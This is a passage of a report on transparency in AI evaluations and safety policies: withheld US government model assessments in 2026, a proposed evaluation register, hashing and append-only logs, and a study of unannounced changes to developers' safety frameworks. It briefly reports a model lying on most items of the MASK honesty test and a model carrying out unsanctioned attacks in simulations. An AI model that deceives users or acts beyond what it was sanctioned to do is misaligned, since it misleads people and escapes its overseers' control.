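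Stavins did not think the delegates had behaved improperly, since they were there to protect their countries' interests. Three other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, wrote in *Science* that summer to defend some of the cuts. They pointed out that choosing how to group countries has political implications, because it affects who appears responsible for emissions. The grouping can therefore favour one side of a negotiation even when the graph is accurate.

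The damage was limited because the deleted findings survived in the full report, which governments accept without rewriting, and readers could compare the approved summary with the authors' final draft. But the published comments do not explain the cuts, because delegates negotiated the cuts aloud, partly in small groups. Outside observers such as the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* report on these meetings and often name the countries that objected, but their summaries are selective. The IPCC's and OIRA's logs both miss the most political editing, since the IPCC's stops just before it and OIRA's begins just after.

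### Printing the other side's reply

Air accident investigators and government auditors have a simpler rule, which lets an interested party have its disagreement printed with the report. They do not have to publish every edit.

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's aviation agency ICAO maintains, applies to air accidents that involve more than one country. The investigating state must send its draft report to other states with an interest, such as the one where the aircraft was built. If one of them comments within 60 days, the investigators must either amend the draft to include the substance of the comments or, if that state wishes, append them to the final report. A state can have its comments appended only if they concern specific technical points on which the states could not agree.

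Ethiopia's report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX shows how the rule can fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the draft paid too little attention to the crew's performance and asked for its comments to appear with the final report. When Ethiopia published the report in December 2022, it included only a link to an earlier version of those comments. The NTSB objected and published the current version itself. Ethiopia had broken the rule, but it could not keep the comments from readers because the NTSB was free to release its own copy. An AI developer or evaluator would need the same freedom, which a nondisclosure agreement might take away.

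American government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, require auditors to obtain the views of the officials they have audited and include those views in the report, in full or in summary. If the auditors disagree with an objection, they must explain why, and if they find it valid, they must change the report. They can accept oral comments, but should then let the officials check the summary of those comments for accuracy.

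GAO's own audits of OIRA followed this procedure. GAO sent OMB a draft of the first on August 8, 2003, received a reply on September 2, and printed the reply as an appendix. In 2009, the EPA and FDA replied with records that GAO had requested during the audit but not received. GAO mentioned the records in its findings, noting that it had not had time to analyse them and that both agencies had failed to provide them earlier. Readers can therefore see how the audited agencies affected the report.

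The Department of Transportation sent GAO only "technical comments", which the 2009 audit mentions but does not reproduce. Technical comments are usually small corrections, but an agency can also use the label to ask for a change without having its request published.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it records | Who is named | When readers see it | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
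| Executive Order 12866 | Substantive changes, and those OIRA suggested | OIRA as an office | After publication, with no deadline | Changes agreed before formal submission |
| EPA chemical assessments, from 2009 | Other agencies' written comments and some responses | The commenting agency | When the EPA releases the assessment | Requests made by phone or in meetings |
| IPCC review | Written comments and the authors' responses | The expert or government | After the IPCC finishes the report | Changes negotiated at the approval meeting |
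| ICAO Annex 13 | Technical disagreements that remain | The commenting state | With the final report | Changes the investigators accepted |
| Yellow Book | The audited body's views and the auditors' answer | The audited body | With the audit | Technical comments, and changes the auditors accepted |

The states that reply want the rules on replies to work, an advantage that the table does not show. A state that disagrees with an accident report has good reason to insist that readers see its objection, and will complain if they can't. Under Executive Order 12866, the agency and OIRA both know about the edits, but neither gains much from publicising them. This may help to explain why OIRA showed so little interest in improving compliance.

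However, a reply shows only the disagreements that remain. If a developer persuades an evaluator to delete a damaging sentence, the developer has nothing left to object to, so the deletion won't appear in its reply. An evaluation report needs both a log of the changes the evaluator accepted and a printed reply with the objections it rejected.

### Changes to health data in 2025

Rules about drafts do not protect a document after publication. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (*The Lancet*, 2025), Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared 232 public health datasets that federal agencies had modified between January 20 and March 25, 2025 with archived copies. They found that agencies had substantially altered 114 of the datasets (49%) and had logged or otherwise indicated the change in only 15 of those 114.

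In 106 of the altered datasets, someone had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". President Trump had told agencies to make this substitution in an executive order on his first day in office, so the reason was publicly known. The change could mislead even if the numbers stayed the same. If a survey had asked people about their gender, a column headed "sex" misdescribes their answers, and a researcher who combines it with older data may treat answers to two different questions as answers to the same one.

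The sample consisted of datasets that agencies had modified during two unusual months, so the 49% does not apply to federal data in general. The finding about logging is more troubling, because the Paperwork Reduction Act already required agencies to give adequate notice when they substantially modified significant information products. An agency could argue that a new column heading is not a substantial modification, much as others had argued about "substantive" changes to regulations. For 99 of the 114 datasets, people who relied on the official page could learn of the change only by comparing the page with an older copy.

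## US government AI evaluations withdrawn or withheld in 2026

An outsider with an archived copy of a dataset can discover that an agency has changed it, but not that the agency has withheld a finished report. In 2026, US officials took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements, reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, and refused to release the rules of a new testing programme. The evidence for some of these events is a signed letter or a public web page, and for others it is unnamed sources in news reports.

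| Date (2026) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 5–11 | The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then removes the page | A news agency checked the website |
| June 9 | A newspaper reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| July | CAISI publishes two more assessments, both of Chinese models | The assessments |
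| August 3–4 | The White House completes a testing framework but does not plan to publish it | A White House statement and unnamed sources |
| August 13 | A congressman asks why the reports have stopped | A signed letter |
| September | A lawsuit produces 132 heavily redacted pages | The pages, which the plaintiff posted |
| October 30 | The government withholds 30 records on the framework in full | A letter and index, which the plaintiff posted |
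| November 8 | A news agency reports that officials have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### The deleted agreements page

On May 5, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models for security flaws before release. By the afternoon of May 11, the announcement page showed only an error message, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

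A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported a possible reason in an article that Hindustan Times also published, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had instructed CAISI to remove the announcement while the officials finished an executive order on AI.

Removing the page did not necessarily cancel the agreements, but a reader who found the error message could not tell whether they were still in force. A short notice would have been enough if it had given the date of the removal, the office that ordered it, and whether the companies were still submitting models.

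### The order to stop publishing

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2. A week later, the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally, and two sources told Transformer the same in July.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that the entire administration was working closely together and Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In her quoted remarks, she neither confirmed nor denied the halt.

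The order suggests a security argument for withholding results. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help a criminal do the same, so officials have good reason to keep some details secret. But CAISI's reports also contain overall scores and comparisons between models, which would be much less useful to an attacker.

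The Journal's sources also described a struggle over who should control the testing. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. None of the sources said that officials wanted to suppress a particular finding. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged the administration to preserve the centre's power, which suggests that at least part of the industry did not want CAISI to be quiet.

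The first objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator and member of the president's party. In Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated June 26, he supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

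Some evaluations still came out after the halt. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's article. The same month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, approved these two reports individually or relaxed the order, but they have not publicly stated the rule.

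If officials did exempt Chinese models, the published reports are a biased sample, even if all their numbers are correct. Readers would learn much more about the security flaws of Chinese models than about those of the American models that CAISI tests.

### Missing findings on censorship

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on August 13, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings about censorship by Chinese models in its latest evaluations (Khanna, 2026). The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the party's talking points and censor their answers, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Censorship was one of the main concerns in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and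 Risks*, from September 2025.

The GLM-5.2 report fits his description. NIST says the report covers the model's "capabilities, security, and safeguards" and does not mention censorship. CAISI may have stopped running the censorship tests, or it may have run them and withheld the results. An edit history of the report would not show which happened if no draft mentioned censorship.

Khanna also asked for specific justifications for removing the agreements page and blocking the assessments, and set a deadline of September 1. More than two months after the deadline, the White House did not answer a news agency's specific questions about the centre.

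### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order also led to a voluntary framework under which the government can examine advanced models before their release. The Next Web reported in August that the framework gave the government a 30-day preview, and that the tests and the thresholds for including a model were classified but the framework itself was not. The White House nevertheless planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, not outside researchers, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

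Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replied that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme worked. The argument that the document was still evolving is weak, since officials could publish dated versions so readers could follow the changes.

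Many groups wanted the framework released. The conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress were among the groups that signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed on September 1, argued that the value of these records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

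The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. He did not count the redacted pages but posted images of the first 20. He learned little from the file except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

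Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30, 12 weeks after the original request, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold all of them on grounds that included national security and commercial confidentiality. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

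The government also had to supply an index describing each record it withheld. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a summary by a little-known news site, the index lists the following:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming "trusted partners" that the government had cleared to use a model before its release.

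The government sent the first message in this list 36 days before the date on the finished framework, so it was already clearing organisations for early access while the rules were still in draft. Outsiders learned this from the index, without seeing the text of the messages.

Protect Democracy is seeking the rules for testing models and the names of the people and companies involved, not the test results, so even a complete victory might not make any evaluations public.

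### CAISI's informal line to the White House

On November 8, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been given an informal line to a White House office. AP withheld the names of its sources, two former government officials, to protect current staff from repercussions. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

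AP reported that some critics fear the White House could use this position to have the centre's findings "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry. The letters, court filings and news reports described here show evaluations being withdrawn or withheld, but none identifies a CAISI finding that officials altered. However, an informal arrangement makes later alterations harder to trace, because a formal White House role in reviewing reports would probably come with a document stating who could comment and when.

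Others told AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because its independence has not brought it much influence. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer found that its results had little effect on the decision. UK AISI still publishes even though it is also close to the head of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

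The effect depends on how the White House uses the connection. Leung can take technical findings to the prime minister, which is different from a political office telling scientists what they may release. The centre is poorly placed to resist such instructions. The White House removed one director in April after four days, his successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST was still filling in as director in November.

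The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. It said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

### What UK AISI published in the same months

UK AISI continued to report on both Chinese and American models. In July, it published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its main result, that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In September, while CAISI was reportedly under orders not to publish, UK AISI publicly described unsanctioned attacks that GPT-6 Astra, a leading American model, carried out in simulations.

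CAISI and UK AISI both wrote about GLM-5.2 in July, so readers could compare their findings. CAISI estimated a six-month gap overall, while UK AISI found that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills the model was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. The two figures measure different things, so they are complementary.

UK AISI also announced in July that it planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the model's weights. Because of this announcement, readers would know to ask why if the results never appeared.

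CAISI's small budget may explain some of the difference in output, but it does not explain the order to stop publishing in June. AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, while Transformer includes half of a two-year loan and puts the 2026 total at $15 million. CAISI had the same budget on May 1, when it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The evaluation found the model about eight months behind leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

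The British record is incomplete too, because UK AISI's public posts cannot tell a reader how many other evaluations it has finished.

### A public register of evaluations

A public register of every evaluation that an institute starts could reveal reports that officials stopped before publication, which an edit history cannot do.

Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the Food and Drug Administration's list of 74 trials. Judging by the articles, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% successful. Most of the unsuccessful trials had never appeared in a journal, so comparing the published articles with their earlier drafts would not have revealed them.

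The table shows what a register could contain, with an invented example.

| Field | Invented entry | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Number and evaluator | 2026-17, government institute | A gap in the numbering shows that someone has removed an entry |
| Model and developer | "Model A"; name to follow on release | Readers can later match the test to a product |
| Subjects tested | Cyberattacks, biology | Readers can see when an institute drops a subject such as censorship |
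| Start and finish | March 2, April 10 | Separates an abandoned test from an unpublished one |
| Who received the results | The developer and two agencies | Shows who can act on findings the public cannot see |
| Status | Withheld on April 24 | Shows that a finished report exists |
| Decision | Department's security adviser; details could help attackers | Identifies the office that must justify the decision |
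| Next review | October 24 | Stops a temporary delay from quietly becoming permanent |
| Hash of the final report | Recorded on April 10 | Shows whether a later release is the same text |

The institute should create the entry when it first gets access to a model for testing. If it waited until the report was finished, an official could keep an evaluation off the register by stopping it early. The institute could keep the entry private until the developer releases the model, but for no more than perhaps six months, so that entries for unreleased models do not stay hidden indefinitely.

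The index in the Protect Democracy case shows that the government can publicly describe secret documents without revealing their contents. Getting that index took a lawsuit, but a register would routinely provide similar information.

If an institute normally published its cyber results but labeled them "withheld" for one model, attackers might guess that the model was unusually dangerous, and customers might suspect a serious flaw. Developers that submit models voluntarily might then stop doing so. The institute could reduce this problem by withholding the same category of detail for every model, so that readers could infer little from the label about any particular one.

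Where even that is too risky, the institute could publish quarterly totals of evaluations started, finished, published and withheld. NIST has already disclosed roughly how many evaluations CAISI has completed, so it evidently considers a total safe to release. But a single total does not show whether publication has slowed. With quarterly totals, readers could see, for example, that the institute had finished ten evaluations in a quarter and published two.

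Officials could also delete the register, as they deleted the agreements page. A body they do not control, such as GAO, should therefore keep a second copy.

The closest current proposal to a register is a fellowship project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The project calls for independent assessment under the June executive order and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. These criteria would show how the government is supposed to decide who gets early access to a model, but not, as a register would, which models it had tested and which results it had withheld.

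## Checking a published record of changes from outside

Anyone who keeps a copy of a published report can later check the publisher's changelog against it. This requires no special access, but it does require an earlier copy that others have reason to trust. Most of the work is therefore saving and dating copies before anyone knows which ones will matter.

### Comparing two versions

1. Save the file on the day of release and at regular intervals afterward, because the publisher can replace it without changing its name or address. Save the page that links to it as well, since some publishers put their changelog there.
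2. Compute a hash of each copy. If two copies have the same hash, they are identical and there is nothing to compare.
3. If the hashes differ, extract the text from both copies and run a comparison program, which lists every passage that differs. Check charts and links by eye.
4. Decide which differences are material.
5. Look for each material change in the publisher's account, then look for each entry of that account in the text. The first search finds silent changes, and the second finds entries that describe a change wrongly or give the wrong section.

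*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, found that the third step is more error-prone than it looks. OpenAI's April 2025 PDF of its Preparedness Framework contained a second copy of one passage, hidden under the visible text. OpenAI replaced the file in June, and a program that compares the two files reports a difference that no reader could have seen. A comparison can also miss a real change. Google DeepMind corrected a link in its framework in March 2025, but the extracted text doesn't include the link's destination, so the only sign of the correction is a note that Google added to the document.

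Readers can't check a changelog without the earlier versions of the document. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California law, has an itemised changelog covering four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the document, so readers can't confirm the listed changes.

The same company does better with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals. In an update dated May 5, 2026, Anthropic recorded that it had removed a passage on data retention after deciding not to set a new goal on the subject. Anthropic also links to an archive of all its earlier goals.

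### What a hash can show

A hash program computes a short string from every byte of a file. The method Zhu used, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a 300-page system card. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make a different file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

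Anyone who publishes a hash should name the method used, because older methods are weaker. In 2017, researchers made two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard method. Publishers should also give all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash. Zhu's paper prints only the first eight for each file and leaves the full hashes to a public data release. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, which is plenty for catching an accidental mix-up, but a forger could make tiny variations to a fake until the first eight characters of its hash matched.

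A file's hash can change even when nothing important in it has. ConductAtlas recorded a new hash for the web page of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on July 18, 2026, after OpenAI removed an option to listen to the article. The framework itself was the same. Many web pages also contain code that changes on every visit, so two people who save the same page a minute apart may get different hashes. It is usually better to hash a web page's extracted text as well as the saved file.

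### Timestamps and append-only logs

A hash contains no date. A developer that prints a hash beside its report can later replace both, and an outsider who produces an older copy may have no proof of when they saved it. A trusted timestamp solves this with the help of a third party, the timestamping authority:

1. The person holding the file computes its hash and sends only the hash to the authority.
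2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together, using a secret digital key.
3. The holder keeps the signed record with the file.
4. Later, anyone can hash the file again, compare the result with the hash in the record, and check the signature with the authority's public key.

If everything matches, the file existed no later than the recorded time, assuming the authority was honest and nobody had stolen its key. The authority never sees the file, so an evaluator can timestamp a confidential draft.

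But a timestamp does not show that the publisher had released the file by then. It also doesn't stop someone from timestamping three versions and later revealing only the most convenient one. An append-only public log makes this harder, because outsiders can see that there were three entries. People can add to such a log but can't alter or remove earlier entries without others noticing. A simple one works like this:

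1. The publisher hashes the first version of a report and adds an entry with the title, the date and the hash.
2. When it revises the report, it adds a second entry, which also contains a hash of the whole first entry.
3. Every later entry contains a hash of the entry before it.
4. Outsiders regularly save the hash of the newest entry.

If the publisher secretly changes the date in the first entry, the hash of that entry will no longer match the one stored in the second. The publisher could recompute every later entry, but then the newest hash would differ from the one that outsiders had saved.

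Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a reader can confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one by checking about 20 hashes. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent security certificates. The main weakness is that an operator could show one log to the public and another to a regulator. Readers have to compare their saved hashes with each other to detect this.

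Hashes, timestamps and logs don't show that an entry is true. When OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench runs for GPT-6 Astra, the card with the wrong scores would still have had a valid hash and timestamp. If a developer removed a damaging result from a draft before release, the log would start with the cleaned-up version. A log also can't include a version that nobody submitted, or show why someone made a change. These tools make it difficult to lie later about what a file contained on a particular date, which is useful but fairly narrow.

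### The Internet Archive and Watchtower

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Anyone can use its Wayback Machine to look up a page by date or ask it to save one. These copies are good evidence in a dispute because the Archive is neither the publisher nor the critic. Fortune used archived snapshots to reconstruct OpenAI's changes to the Astra scores.

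Zhu took 14 files from the Archive, many of which would have been hard to find elsewhere. Developers had replaced eight documents in his collection without giving them a new version number, and the originals of seven of these came from the Archive.

The Archive visits pages at irregular intervals, however, so it can miss a version that was online for only an afternoon. It may remove pages when a site's owner asks, and a saved page can combine text from one day with an image from another. In October 2024, a cyberattack took the Wayback Machine offline for several days. Anyone who expects to need a file should ask the Archive to save it and also keep their own copy.

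The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, runs a monitor called Watchtower. Its staff log edits to the companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits, and look for conduct that breaks the policies. Gallagher describes several of their cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

In August 2025, xAI adopted a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Zhu's comparison of later versions shows that the limit was still in the December 2025 framework, but that xAI replaced it in June 2026 with general criteria that contain no number. xAI published no account of the revision, so someone who read only the current framework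 would not know that there had been a numerical limit.

The Midas Project also makes formal accusations. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote near the start of its safety report that it was activating the safeguards for the model's risk rating. On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

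A program comparing two versions of a file would not have found this, because the conflict was between two different documents. Watchtower's staff can find such conflicts because they read for meaning. Their conclusions are also arguments by an organisation that wants stricter rules, so readers should check the quoted passages for themselves.

### The missing ASL-4 commitment

In 2025, a journalist accused Anthropic of dropping a promise without announcing it, then learned that a redline showed the change. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and defined ASL-2 and ASL-3. The promise was to define ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3. Defining a level early prevents the company from adjusting the definition to suit a model it has already built.

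In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the company's latest policy did not define ASL-4, although the company had promised to define it. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's version history, a web page describing the major changes to the policy, did not mention the removal of the promise. After publishing his article, Lovely added that a redline linked from the same page did cover the change.

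Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but only to readers who opened the marked-up PDF. Lovely does not say which redline it was. In Zhu's inventory, Anthropic's redlines begin with version 2.2, from May 2025, and the October 2024 revision has only an itemised changelog. A reader who followed the spokesperson's reference to October 2024 could easily have looked in the wrong place.

Anthropic and Lovely also disagreed about how much the company had dropped. Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. He replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to the threshold. Anthropic had adopted the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without deciding that Opus 4 needed them, so arguably it had not yet reached ASL-3. Readers can use a redline to confirm that the wording changed,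 but not to determine whether the company broke its promise.

In Lovely's view, Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to need approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. That standard would exclude few changes, because the policy has the board approve changes in consultation with the trust, and the wording Anthropic quoted to him makes no exception for small ones.

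### How Zhu measured silent changes

In September 2026, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how often developers' accounts omit changes like this. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one numbered or dated version, and he tracked 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly, such as "we may consult outside experts".

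He classed a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, or if it changed who had to act or what the developer would disclose. He then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision and put it into one of three groups.

| Group | What a reader of the account would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog states that its response to a "high" risk rating went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
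| Partly announced | Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, without saying that the interval had gone from six months to twelve |
| Silent | Nothing about the change | OpenAI added that smaller models made from one below its "High" threshold would ordinarily need no further safeguards |

Partly announced changes are the difficult group, because Microsoft's readers learned where to look but not what they would find. Zhu therefore calculates two rates. The strict silent revision rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. If a revision contains M material changes, of which P are partly announced and S are silent:

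- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu classed 28 as announced, 31 as partly announced and 27 as silent. The strict rate of silent changes includes the partly announced ones and is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%. The lenient rate excludes them and is 27 / 86, or 31%.

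Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was giving up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. The account did not mention that Anthropic had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance framework.

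Even some of the 28 announced changes would have surprised a careful reader. Version 2.2 contained a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances, which version 3.0 omitted. The passage that Zhu cites as announcing this says only that Anthropic would adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". He first classed the change as partly announced, then reclassified it as announced because the passage covers a whole class of commitments and gives the direction of change.

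### What he found

Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
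| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Three large revisions, two by Anthropic and one by Meta, supply almost two-thirds of the changes, but they do not explain the result, since the simple average of the eight strict rates is 66%. The choice of unit matters more. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, because a section counted as announced if any one of its changes was announced.

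The pooled rates leave out xAI's 88 material changes because there was no account to compare them with. Counting these unexplained changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, and including those would lower both rates.

He separately tested one of the redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The redline marked all five material changes. Without it, a reader of Anthropic's two written summaries would have learned nothing about one change and only the general subject of another. The redline did not show whether those two changes made the policy stricter, so a reader would still have had to work that out.

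Zhu argues that listing changes one by one is more informative than writing at length, but his evidence is weak. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, but the correlation of –0.58 could easily arise by chance among eight revisions. It shrinks to –0.13 when he divides the number of items by the number of material changes. The redline is better evidence, although it comes from a single small revision.

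Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes new commitments, of which Zhu counted 173. With those included, the share falls to about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

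A weakening is not necessarily a bad decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but warns that other developers may use the revision as an excuse. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that strict commitments put Anthropic under "enormous" pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. If so, loosening a safety framework might make the company's evaluation reports more honest.

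Developers were less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient definition, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a change in either case, but less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. For example, when Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its risk thresholds, it had removed a number from one of them. The old threshold gave a doubling of the pace of AI development as an example of acceleration, while the new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder for an evaluator to test a model against.

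The statistical evidence for the gap is moderate. Zhu's test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share the same authors and account. The gap runs in the expected direction in seven of the eight revisions. If there were no real difference, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. Some comparisons also rest on very few cases. For example, OpenAI's revision contained only two strengthenings.

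Zhu also found nine cases where a developer had replaced a file with different text under the same version label. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a contributor's misspelled surname. The only two material changes were in one file, Meta's framework, which Meta replaced by late March 2025. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so models that only equalled the most advanced ones were no longer covered. It also changed the condition for withholding a model from release. Both texts were labelled "version 1.1", so a citation of that version could refer to either.

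### How far to trust the figures

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, proposed the hypothesis and made the final decisions. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models ran all the checks on whether another coder would reach the same answers. No other person coded the changes independently. A human check would be especially welcome because Anthropic is one of the companies in the study and has published more framework versions than any other. Zhu released the coding rules and materials so that others can do this check.

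The coders agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Both rates depend on that last judgement. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two Claude models that had not taken part in the first round scored 0.59 and 0.60 against his final codes on the announcement question, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions.

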